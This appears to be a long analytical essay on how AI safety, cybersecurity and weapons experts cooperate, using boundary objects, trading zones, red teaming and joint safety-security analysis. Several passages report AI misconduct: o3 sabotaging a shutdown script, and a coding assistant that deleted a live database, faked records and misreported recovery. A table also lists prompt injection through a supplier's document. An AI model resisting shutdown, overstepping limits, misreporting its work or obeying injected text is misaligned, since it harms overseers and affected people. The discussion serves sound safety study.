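The department also tests AI models. According to Judge Lin's order, the department and the companies that run its cloud computers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, comparing its behaviour on realistic tasks with that of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only answers the department's questions.

Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic's limits prohibited only things that nobody intended to do, and the remaining issue was the principle that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company that reserves control over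 lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on it. As an example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the department to phone the company for permission if it ever needed an exception.

The principle is sound for most military purchases, and elected officials are more accountable to the public than a company's executives. But Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. The limit on autonomous warfare rested mainly on the claim that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which resembles Thiokol's advice that NASA should not launch the shuttle below 53°F. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason to insist on such a limit, and a customer who doubts it can ask for a test. The limit on surveillance rested mostly on a political judgement. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance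 that existing law was not written to address. Neither a test of the model nor a lawyer's review could settle that, because Anthropic's complaint was about the law itself, so Congress is the natural place to decide it.

The department's confidence in its own testing is also in tension with its argument in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect the company's moral views. Judge Lin noted that the department had not explained why its tests would miss such a change. The two positions can both hold, because tests of ordinary tasks measure a model's average performance, while a saboteur would choose a rare situation that nobody had tested. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

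But that argument applies equally to the department's other suppliers. Judge Lin recorded the department's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for treating Claude differently. If testing cannot detect hidden behaviour in Claude, it cannot detect it in a rival's model either, whether a company put it there or training produced it by accident. GAO also found that the independent office that oversees weapons testing has lost staff. The department's reply would be more convincing if outsiders with security clearances could examine how it tests AI models, as the Drell panel examined nuclear weapons.

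### Human control in November 2026

In November 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese government's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

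Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the affirmation. It is fairly clear what human control would mean in this case, because a nuclear launch is a single decision.

Bessent's wording covers far more decisions but requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds checking each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. By their account, a human was involved every time. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and said analysts examined each one independently.

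## Boundary objects and trading zones: how groups cooperate without agreeing

Presidents Trump and Xi could both endorse human control of AI partly because neither had to say exactly what it meant. Vague wording like this can hide a disagreement until it matters. But sociologists and historians of science have also found people who worked together successfully for decades while understanding their common work quite differently. Their research helps distinguish useful vagueness from dangerous vagueness.

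### A museum of Californian animals

The best-known study, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), describes how people with little in common built the collection of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, paid for the museum because she wanted a record of animals that were vanishing as farms and towns spread. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, while trappers wanted money. The university wanted prestige, and its president seemed to value the museum by how much Alexander spent on it.

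Grinnell gave the others exact instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they caught it and what the habitat was like, without trying to convert them to his theory. Star and Griesemer think this worked because he standardised how people did the job and left them to their own reasons for doing it. A collector could follow the rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, and Grinnell could compare specimens that strangers had gathered years apart. The rules also had to be simple enough for somebody camping in the wilderness to follow. Even so, Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to stop a trapper from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls.

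Star and Griesemer coined the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups use together but understand differently. A boundary object is loosely defined when the groups share it and more tightly defined when one group works with it alone. They found four types at the museum, and the imagined chemical plant could have all four.

| Type | What it is | At the museum | At the chemical plant |
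|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimens | An archive of past accidents and break-ins |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | A species | A textbook diagram of a reactor |
| Coincident boundaries | Things with the same outline but different contents | Maps of California, with campsites on the collectors' and ecological zones on the biologists' | Site maps, with cameras on the guards' and tanks on the chemists' |
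| Standardised form | A fixed layout for sending information between groups | The form a collector filled in for each animal | The stock record |

Star and Griesemer conclude that people do not need consensus to cooperate. But the museum was a favourable case. Alexander paid the salaries, hired and fired the staff and approved the expeditions, so she could settle most disputes, and hardly anyone's success came at another's expense. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell less of the collectors' stories than of the director's and patron's, because the university kept the director's and patron's letters. The records would therefore contain little about a trapper who gave up in disgust.

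The plant's stock record shows a danger in relying on boundary objects. The production manager and the weapons inspector can share the record without learning each other's jobs, but this also means that neither knows enough about how the other uses it to notice when an AI agent has altered it.

The list of warning signs that the US nuclear weapons agency gave Anthropic is a better model. The agency's experts saw the list as a summary of classified knowledge, while Anthropic's staff used it as a specification for a classifier. By exchanging test results, the two groups could find where they had understood it differently.

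### Trading without a common language

Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics each have their own journals, conferences and standards of proof. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison explains how they cooperate by comparing them with peoples who trade. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, landowners regard money as neutral and able to grow into capital. Some of the peasants who deal with them hide a banknote during a child's christening, believing that the note will receive the baptism and later return to its owner with other notes. The two sides can still agree on the price of eggs. Galison calls a setting where groups coordinate in this limited way a trading zone.

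His example from physics is a dispute in the early 1900s over the mass of the electron. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, though they disagreed about the electron's shape. Albert Einstein did not try to explain the mass that way. Yet all three accepted that experiments on fast electrons, bent by electric and magnetic fields, could count against their theories. Lorentz conceded prematurely when early results contradicted his theory, as later experiments were more favorable to it. Einstein doubted the quality of the experimenter's work but never said it was irrelevant.

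Trading partners need some common words, and Galison borrows three terms from linguistics to describe how developed their shared language becomes. A jargon is a handful of expressions for one purpose. A pidgin is a simplified language that speakers of different languages create to deal with one another, and it is nobody's mother tongue. When children grow up speaking an expanded pidgin, it becomes a creole, rich enough for poetry or for discussing language itself. In science, the equivalent of a creole is a new field in which students can train from the start. Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007), notes on one of Galison's talks, lists nanotechnology and string theory among the newer fields that have gone through these stages.

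AI safety and cybersecurity already share some jargon. "Prompt injection", for instance, is named after an older attack on databases. AI security may be turning into a creole, but most people who work in it were still trained in other fields.

Galison also describes unusually successful trade at the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In late 1940 physicists and electrical engineers worked at neighbouring desks in one room. One physicist explained that seminars rarely went into enough detail and written reports were either too detailed or went unread. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to replace a complicated component with an imaginary simple circuit that behaved the same way from the outside. Galison argues that this habit of leaving out what nobody could measure later shaped Schwinger's work on quantum theory.

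Sitting together is not enough, as the CIA official who worked inside the FBI in 2001 found. The radar laboratory probably differed because its people had to build one device and would all have failed if it did not work.

### Simulating the hydrogen bomb

Galison's fullest example, in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, comes from the weapons community. After the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb would work. No laboratory could reproduce its temperatures of around a hundred million degrees, and the equations were too hard to solve. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others therefore developed a method that their colleague Nicholas Metropolis named Monte Carlo, after the casino.

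The idea is easiest to see in solitaire. Calculating the chance of winning a game is hopelessly complicated, but anyone can play a few hundred games and count the wins. The scientists did the same with neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear explosion going. In a given material, the chance that a neutron travels a distance $d$ without hitting anything is

$$\lambda = 10^{-fd}$$

where $f$ is larger for materials that stop neutrons more readily. To simulate one flight, the computer picks a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and works backwards to the distance:

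$$d = -\frac{\log_{10} \lambda}{f}$$

If $f$ is 0.1 per centimetre, a random number of 0.5 gives a flight of about 3 centimetres, and a rarer 0.01 gives 20 centimetres. More random numbers determine whether the neutron bounces off a nucleus, is absorbed by it, or splits it and releases other neutrons. In von Neumann's plan, the computer would follow a hundred neutrons for a very short time, work out how far they had pushed the surrounding material, and correct their paths until they agreed with the material's movement. Then it would move on to the next instant.

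No one profession could do all this. Physicists knew how neutrons behave, mathematicians and statisticians understood sampling, and electrical engineers built the machines. Many of the early programmers were women, including Klara von Neumann. Her husband, John, estimated that one person calculating by hand would need 211 years to simulate a single explosion.

These people had to agree on what to call random. Von Neumann's recipe for random numbers was to square an eight-digit number, take the middle eight digits of the result, and repeat. A puzzled physicist at Oak Ridge, another weapons laboratory, wrote to ask whether he really expected to get an endless series of random numbers from a single starting number. Von Neumann replied that no such procedure could produce true randomness, because a machine that stores ten digits must start repeating itself after at most ten billion numbers. He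 only needed a few thousand that looked random enough. He and Ulam had widened the meaning of "random" to include numbers that were good enough for the job.

The scientists who used simulations never agreed on what a simulation was. Many called their runs experiments and checked them for errors as they would check laboratory equipment. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought that nature was fundamentally random, so a simulation came closer to it than any equation could. Scientists who thought that equations captured reality saw simulation as one more way to approximate the answer. Both sides could still run the same program and use the same result.

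In 1950, calculations by Ulam and others indicated that the hydrogen bomb design favoured by the physicist Edward Teller would fail, which Teller took badly. Early the next year, he and Ulam found a different design, and the United States tested a bomb based on it in 1952, destroying an island.

Some of the participants had also disagreed about whether anyone should build such a weapon. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, argued publicly against it and hoped it would prove impossible. A simulation could not settle the moral question. But according to Galison, argument among scientists with access to the secret nearly ended once the new design looked workable, and Bethe stopped objecting. Cooperating on a technical problem can distract people from asking whether they should solve it. AI safety researchers who join a company to make its models safer face a similar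 risk.

AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons experts will find it harder to trade ideas than the Los Alamos scientists did. Those scientists had a common sponsor and all understood advanced mathematics, and a few, like von Neumann and Enrico Fermi, moved easily between fields. Even so, their methods did not spread easily. Programs fell out of use when the people who wrote them changed jobs, because much of the necessary knowledge was never written down.

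### Interpreters and forced trade

Galison's physicists mostly traded willingly, but the history of pidgins includes a good deal of force. In what is now Papua New Guinea, British colonial police adopted a simplified version of the Motu language, and the men they arrested carried it home to their villages. In a 2007 article, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman therefore classified trading zones partly by whether both sides take part willingly.

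| | The cultures merge | The cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides are willing | A new common language and perhaps a new field, such as biochemistry | Boundary objects, or people who can interpret |
| One side is forced | The stronger group's language replaces the other's | The weaker group obeys without sharing the purpose, like galley slaves |

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 was an attempt to replace voluntary trade with forced trade. A government might get a model that way, but it would have more trouble getting engineers to tell it what they suspect is wrong with the model.

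Interpreters need what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he could not have run their experiments. In 2006 he and one of the physicists answered the same questions, and nine specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. The test excluded mathematics, so it showed only that he could discuss the subject convincingly.

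A 2026 account by someone who has worked in machine learning, cybersecurity and national security describes translating between AI safety and cybersecurity. According to the account, AI safety researchers use "AI security" to mean keeping powerful systems from escaping control, while cybersecurity staff think of leaked data, ransomware and failed audits. The translator now runs a company that sells courses to security teams, advertised as compliance and risk training because employers pay for that. Students build and attack a small model, and later discuss AI safety, including Bostrom's paperclip machine. The translator reports that by the end they are typically alarmed and want to do something about it.

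This report comes from one person, who earns money from the courses and teaches people who have already agreed to learn about AI. Nobody has measured whether the students did anything differently at work. The account is more convincing about why such interpreters are scarce. Most security staff are paid to prevent this month's attack, and those who become interested in AI safety often cannot find a job that would use what they know.

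### Territory and interests

Experts may also have reasons to keep their fields apart. In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to win authority, money or independence. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall emphasised that science was practical and based on evidence when he was competing with the clergy, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions were fair enough, but each time he chose the one that excluded his rivals from science.

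In another of Gieryn's cases, from the early 1980s, American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet armed forces, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences examined the problem. The panel distinguished basic university research from technology with direct military uses, which allowed it to recommend leaving most basic research unrestricted. The distinction was reasonable, and it also protected the academy's own members. The dispute over whether the Hugging Face intrusion was an alignment failure or a security failure also involves professional interests, since the answer affects whose budget should grow.

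The management scholar Paul Carlile explained in 2004 why better communication often fails to overcome such differences. He studied engineers from several departments who shared a tool early in the design of a car. If two groups use a term in the same way, one can send information to the other. If they use it differently, as AI and weapons experts may do with "threat", somebody has to translate. The hardest case is when one group's knowledge creates problems for another. Then at least one group must change how it works, and people do not readily give up methods they have spent years learning.

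At the chemical plant, the security team might ask the production manager to stop the AI agent from editing stock records. The manager could understand the request perfectly and still refuse, because the plant would need more clerks and make less money. A glossary would not help them. American nuclear weapons engineers had the same difficulty when they warned officials about the dangers of old bombs, because the officials preferred to spend the money on new ones.

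### Is everything a boundary object?

After the idea of a boundary object became popular, its inventor, Star (2010), complained in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (French for "This is not a boundary object!") that later writers had concentrated on one feature, that groups can interpret the same object differently. Nearly everything meets that condition. The original idea also required that the object's structure suit the groups' information and work needs, and that people move back and forth between the loose common version and their own precise ones. Star added that the concept is not useful at every scale.

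The computer scientist Charlotte Lee found another limit of boundary objects in 2007. She followed a team designing a museum exhibition and saw people pass around sketches, tables and drafts that had no settled form. The team used these "boundary negotiating artifacts", as Lee named them, to argue about what the exhibition was and who was responsible for which part. Grinnell's collectors could cooperate without arguing because their forms already existed, but people starting something new have to argue over what the forms should contain.

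*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) applies Lee's idea to the regulatory sandboxes that the European Union's AI Act requires. A sandbox here is an arrangement in which a company develops an AI system under a regulator's guidance, not the isolated computer that engineers call a sandbox. The developers rarely know the law and the regulators may know little about testing, so they have to interpret the test results together. For example, a program that recognises objects correctly 99% of the time might be good enough for a security camera but not for a car that has to avoid pedestrians. Landa-Oregi and colleagues built software that helps users choose tests to match legal requirements and shows everyone the results. They have left its evaluation for later, so it is unclear whether it improves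 anyone's understanding.

Star's stricter definition is a good test for three tools that AI developers and policy researchers have borrowed from other fields. The three expert communities are likely to understand each one differently.

| Tool | AI safety | Cybersecurity | Weapons community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Trying to make a model misbehave | Staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds | Questioning a plan or a weapon's design from an opponent's side |
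| AI safety level | How dangerous a model may be, and what its developer must do about it | Protection against theft by a particular class of attacker | Containment, as in a laboratory that handles dangerous germs |
| Warning indicator | Evidence that a model may be pursuing the wrong goal | Evidence that an intruder is preparing an attack | Evidence of what an enemy intends or is able to do |

### Red teaming

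*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union. The US Army later set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. In the 1980s the NSA began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from cybersecurity, and by 2023 it was familiar enough for the hacker conference DEF CON to hold a very large public exercise on AI models.

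Red teaming an AI model usually produces a set of prompts and the model's answers. A virologist or a nuclear physicist can judge whether an answer is dangerous without knowing how the company trained the model, and the engineers can use the same answer to retrain the model. The record of an exercise can therefore be a boundary object in Star's full sense, provided the specialists see what the engineers do with it and can test the model again.

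The term "red teaming" is not by itself a boundary object. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to assess it. Khlaaf complained that the term means one thing in cybersecurity and another in AI. The military meaning adds to the confusion, because an army planner who hears that a company has red-teamed a model might assume that someone had questioned the decision to build it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anybody writes code, and to ask whether a problem needs AI at all. Such a team might have asked OpenAI what its agents would do with impossible hacking tasks.

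They present this as a return to the original purpose. That is only partly right, because the red pieces in the Prussian game only represented the enemy. A definition that covers all critical thinking would also make it harder to say whether a company had done any red teaming. It would be more useful for a company to state what its testers attacked, what access they had and who could act on the findings.

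### AI safety levels

Anthropic's AI safety levels, introduced in 2023, are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for microbes such as Ebola. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design, and the right one depends on the work being done as well as the microbe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 to the model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it, though it had not established that it was.

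The company uses the level to coordinate several kinds of work. Once a model may be able to help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, one team has to strengthen the filters on its answers and another has to protect the model from theft. The shared number is loosely defined, and each team has a more precise version of what it requires, which is close to what Star meant by a boundary object.

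The comparison with laboratories obscures some differences. Biologists distinguish biosafety, which protects people from accidental exposure to germs, from biosecurity, which prevents the theft or misuse of germs. Anthropic's level 3 is mostly about theft and misuse, so despite its name it is closer to biosecurity. A laboratory also keeps a dangerous germ inside, whereas Anthropic keeps the model's underlying files inside but lets the public talk to the model, relying on filters to make that safe. A biologist who hears "level 3" and thinks of a sealed room would misunderstand how the model is contained.

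Outsiders also have less say. US government inspectors visit laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, while Anthropic writes its own levels, runs or commissions the tests and decides which level applies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different scales with different thresholds. The levels therefore work as a boundary object within one company, but a regulator cannot use them to compare companies as a health inspector can compare two laboratories.

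### A warning scale for loss of control

Intelligence analysts have long listed the things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving missiles, so that they know what to look for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts this method to AI systems that people can no longer restrain or correct. In the report, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift from safe behaviour.

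The list came out of four closed meetings in 2025 with people from AI companies, safety research groups and universities, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. The exercises suggested that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than AI researchers did. In Galison's terms, the meetings were a small trading zone, and the list is the beginning of a pidgin that officials can use without reading the research.

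The groups may still disagree about what an indication means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in early trials by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish its task. An AI safety researcher may see a model resisting control, while a security engineer may ask why a program had permission to edit its own shutdown script. The US military's definition of an indicator refers to "the intention or capability of an adversary", and an intelligence analyst might doubt that a model has intentions. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, but not every model stopped, which could support any of these readings.

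Tkeshelashvili and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining indicators as behaviour. This is sensible because officials need to react before anyone has settled what goals models have. But their list counts experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour as indications, alongside incidents in ordinary use. Such an experiment shows what a model can do, as a missile test does for a missile, but gives little evidence of what is happening outside the laboratory.

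Their warning scale allows for this difference. It runs from level 0, with no indications anywhere, through level 1, with indications only in research, to level 5, where people have lost control and cannot recover it. The levels in between are harder to apply. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated, and isolated incidents in real use belong to level 2. But they also link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and their description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of concealment and measurable harm. It is unclear from their text whether level 4 requires all the listed conditions or only some.

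Two people could therefore accept the scale and place the same incident two levels apart. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today. This is less of a problem with Britain's terrorism threat levels, one of their models, because an official body of analysts sets the current level and the police and other agencies act on it. No government has given anyone the job of setting the level for loss of control over AI.

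## Joint safety and security engineering

A shared form or warning scale lets specialists cooperate while each keeps their own way of thinking. Some engineers have gone further and tried to get safety and security specialists to analyse the same system together. Researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s, but industry has been slow to follow. According to Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, safety and security still have separate standards and processes, and different teams and authorities often assess them.

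Attempts at joint safety and security engineering take two forms. In a merged analysis, one team uses one method to look for both accidental and deliberate causes of harm. In a coordinated analysis, safety and security specialists keep their own methods, and a standard or law specifies when they must compare results.

### A method based on control

The best-known method for analyzing safety and security together comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents involving software. Analysts use fault trees and similar methods mostly to find parts that could break. Leveson points out that an accident can also happen when every part works as specified, because the designers overlooked a combination of circumstances. She therefore treats safety as a control problem. People and machines send commands to a system and receive reports about its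 state, and the analyst looks for commands that could make that state dangerous.

Leveson calls her method systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to deliberate attacks. The paper proposed that security specialists start with the dangerous states a system can enter, which its designers can influence, and consider who might attack it only afterwards.

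Leveson's chapter in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020) uses the example of an airliner's automatic brakes, which pilots can set to come on after landing. If the runway is wet, the wheels may slide without turning, and the braking computer may calculate that the aircraft is still in the air and fail to apply the brakes. An attacker could cause the same error by faking the wheel-speed signal. The safety and security analyses are identical until the last step, where the analyst asks what could have caused the wrong command and adds hostile causes to the list.

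The remedy is often the same too. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast. Leveson notes that a mechanical speed limiter would have protected them whether the bad command came from a worm or a programming error. The chemical plant's spring-loaded valve, discussed earlier, works on the same principle.

### The chemical plant again

The plant's owners could apply the method to their AI agent. They would first list the losses they want to prevent, which are deaths or injuries, destruction of the plant, and phosgene reaching somebody who would use it as a weapon. They would then list the hazards, which are phosgene outside the equipment built to hold it and phosgene missing from the records. Thieves are not on the list because the owners can control whether they keep track of their phosgene but not whether thieves exist.

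The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what, and how each controller finds out what has happened.

| Controller | Can command | Learns the result from |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The agent's production target and limits | Production reports, which the agent writes |
| AI agent | Valves, orders and stock records | Sensors in the pipes and tanks |
| Operators | Any valve, from a screen or by hand | Their screens and what they see on site |
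| Automatic shutdown | The reactor's feed | Its own pressure sensor |
| Security team | The agent's connection to the plant | Network alarms |
| Weapons inspector | Nothing at the plant, but can demand explanations | Stock records, which the agent writes |

The owners and the inspector both depend on the agent to report how it is doing. A careful accountant might have noticed this without a special method.

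For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long. One of the agent's commands opens a transfer valve that lets phosgene flow from the unit that makes it to the reactor that consumes it.

| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The valve stays shut when the phosgene unit is full | A level sensor has stuck at half full | An intruder replays an old sensor reading |
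| The valve opens when the pipe leads to the wrong tank | Workers rerouted the pipe without updating the plan | A hidden instruction in a supplier's document tells the agent to use that tank |
| The valve opens before a repair is complete | A technician signed off the repair too early | Somebody signed it off with a stolen password |
| The valve stays open too long | The agent has learned that long transfers raise output | An intruder has changed the agent's production limits |

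An AI safety researcher would recognise the cause in the middle column of the last row, and a cybersecurity specialist would think of most of the entries in the right-hand column. So far, though, the merged analysis is mainly two lists side by side.

The analysis becomes more useful when the analysts ask the same questions about the security team, whose one command is to disconnect the agent. Disconnecting it during a transfer is dangerous because the valve stays open without a command to close, and phosgene keeps flowing after the reactor has used up its other ingredients. The automatic shutdown would act once the pressure became dangerous, but by then the reactor would contain a lot of unused phosgene.

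A safety team working alone might well include the loss of the agent in its analysis, but as a random fault. Suppose that a fault cuts the agent off once every two years and that transfers take up 5% of the time. A disconnection during a transfer would then happen

$$0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$$

times a year, or once in 40 years, and the operators would probably notice and close the valve. A security team working alone would regard disconnecting the agent as the end of the danger. It would take both teams to see that an intruder could use the disconnection as a weapon. The intruder would not need to control a single valve, only to do something suspicious just as a transfer began, and the security team would do the rest. The 5% drops out of the calculation because the intruder chooses the moment.

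The remedy also requires both kinds of knowledge. Disconnecting the agent should trigger a separate controller that stops phosgene production and then closes the transfer valve. Closing the valve first would trap phosgene in the unit that makes it. OpenAI's new rule of pausing a test when an alert remains in doubt is sensible in a laboratory, but in a plant a pause can itself hurt people.

The method did not guarantee this finding, because somebody had to remember to put the security team in the diagram. An engineer with experience of both fields might also have seen the problem without drawing one.

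### Two analyses with points of contact

Most industrial standards take the coordinated approach. Since 2016, IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants and refineries, has required owners to assess how someone could attack those systems. Detailed cybersecurity rules are in a separate series, IEC 62443. For nuclear plants, IEC 62859 covers how to coordinate the safety and cybersecurity of control systems.

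Companies can adopt this approach without retraining everybody or rewriting the procedures that regulators have approved. But the safety and security teams may each have to revise their designs whenever the other finds a conflict. In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević point out that encrypting a message delays it, which can be a problem when a safety system needs the message within a fixed time. If the teams discover such a conflict late in a project, at least one of them has to redo work.

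### Cars

In July 2015 Wired described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter drove it on a motorway. They got in through the mobile phone connection of the car's entertainment system, changed the software on a chip that linked this system to the car's internal network, and sent commands to the transmission. The Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. At low speeds they could also disable the brakes. Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites the case as a reason for analysing safety and security together.

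Separate analyses could easily have missed this. A team designing a radio has little reason to think of it as part of the brakes, and brake engineers may assume that any message on the internal network comes from another part of the car. A control diagram would have included a path from the radio to the brakes. One safety measure did limit the attack. The brake commands were meant for mechanics, so the car accepted them only at low speed.

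But ignorance is a poor explanation for the Jeep's weakness. University researchers had taken over a different car through its phone connection in 2011. According to press reports, Fiat Chrysler learned of the open connection in January 2014, about 18 months before the recall. Outsiders do not know whether the people who heard about it understood that it gave access to the brakes, so they cannot tell whether a silo caused the delay or someone overrode a known risk.

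The car industry responded by coordinating its safety and cybersecurity work. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers accidental faults in a car's electronics. It rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could stay in control. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks, and rates each one by the damage it could do to safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy, and by how feasible it is. The two standards use matching scales for injury, and both call for companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity staff in contact.

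The safety and security scales for likelihood do not match, for the same reason as at the chemical plant. A fault that is dangerous only on an icy mountain road gets a lower safety rating because cars spend little time on such roads, but an attacker can wait for those conditions. An engineer who copied the safety rating into the security analysis would underestimate the risk of some attacks.

Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show that it can manage cyber risks in its own designs, in suppliers' parts and in cars already on the road before it can get approval for a new model. The European Union applied the regulation to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning its electronics to comply. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, does not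 apply the regulation.

It is unknown whether these rules have prevented any crashes, because criminals are not known to have crashed a car remotely either before or after the rules.

### Nuclear plants

The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA, examined the same problem in a 2010 report, *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24). Some structures serve both purposes, such as a thick concrete containment building that contains radioactive material and keeps attackers out. Others create conflicts. A barrier that delays intruders, for example, can also delay staff during an emergency. The group wanted plants to consider safety and security together from the design stage.

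American plants already had a legal duty of this kind. In 2003 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a Californian campaign group asked the nuclear regulator to make plants check whether changes to their equipment or procedures would weaken their protection against sabotage. The regulator responded in 2009 with rule 10 CFR 73.58, which requires a plant to assess whether a planned change to its equipment, procedures or security arrangements could harm either safety or security. If the plant finds a conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and do something to compensate. For example, scaffolding for a repair might give an intruder a way over a fence, so the plant could post a guard there until the work is finished.

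The rule covers temporary and unplanned changes as well as new construction, and it makes somebody responsible for looking for conflicts. The designers of the reinforced cockpit door had no equivalent rule. But even this one can't supply knowledge, so it still depends on the person making a change realising that it matters to another department.

A 2015 study by Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests how hard that knowledge can be to share. For *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, Caroline Baylon, Roger Brunt and David Livingstone interviewed 30 people who worked on nuclear energy or cybersecurity in several countries. Plant engineers and cybersecurity staff often had trouble communicating, which led to friction. Engineers found the cybersecurity staff's written procedures unclear. The cybersecurity staff often worked away from the plant, and the two groups seldom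 held joint drills for responding to an attack.

This resembles the situation at Davis-Besse before the worm got in. Interviews with 30 people cannot show how common the problem is, and people asked about difficulties will naturally describe some. The researchers also did not count how many hazards, if any, people missed because of the friction.

*The Coupling of Safety and Security* has little direct evidence about daily work. Bieder and Pettersen Gould write that research has concentrated on engineering methods and definitions, and that the few field studies confirm that safety and security work conflict. They mention that after the 2016 bombing of Brussels airport, members of the airport's crisis team had difficulty reaching their crisis room because the government had taken charge of security at the site. A joint analysis could have predicted this conflict, but somebody would still have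 needed the authority to let the team through.

Safety staff depend on people sharing information freely, while security staff have to treat employees as possible threats. An engineer who reports a mistake helps the safety team learn from it, but a saboteur could use the same report to find the plant's weak points.

### Does joint analysis find more?

Researchers have proposed many joint methods but tested few of them. In *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues identified seven, some of which assessed safety and security in sequence. Lisova and colleagues used broader criteria and selected 33 papers from 2012 to 2017 out of 13,711 search results. Of these, 26 proposed a merged analysis. Most demonstrated their method on a case study or an example, and five only sketched it, including Young and Leveson's paper. Only one of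 the 33 reported an empirical study.

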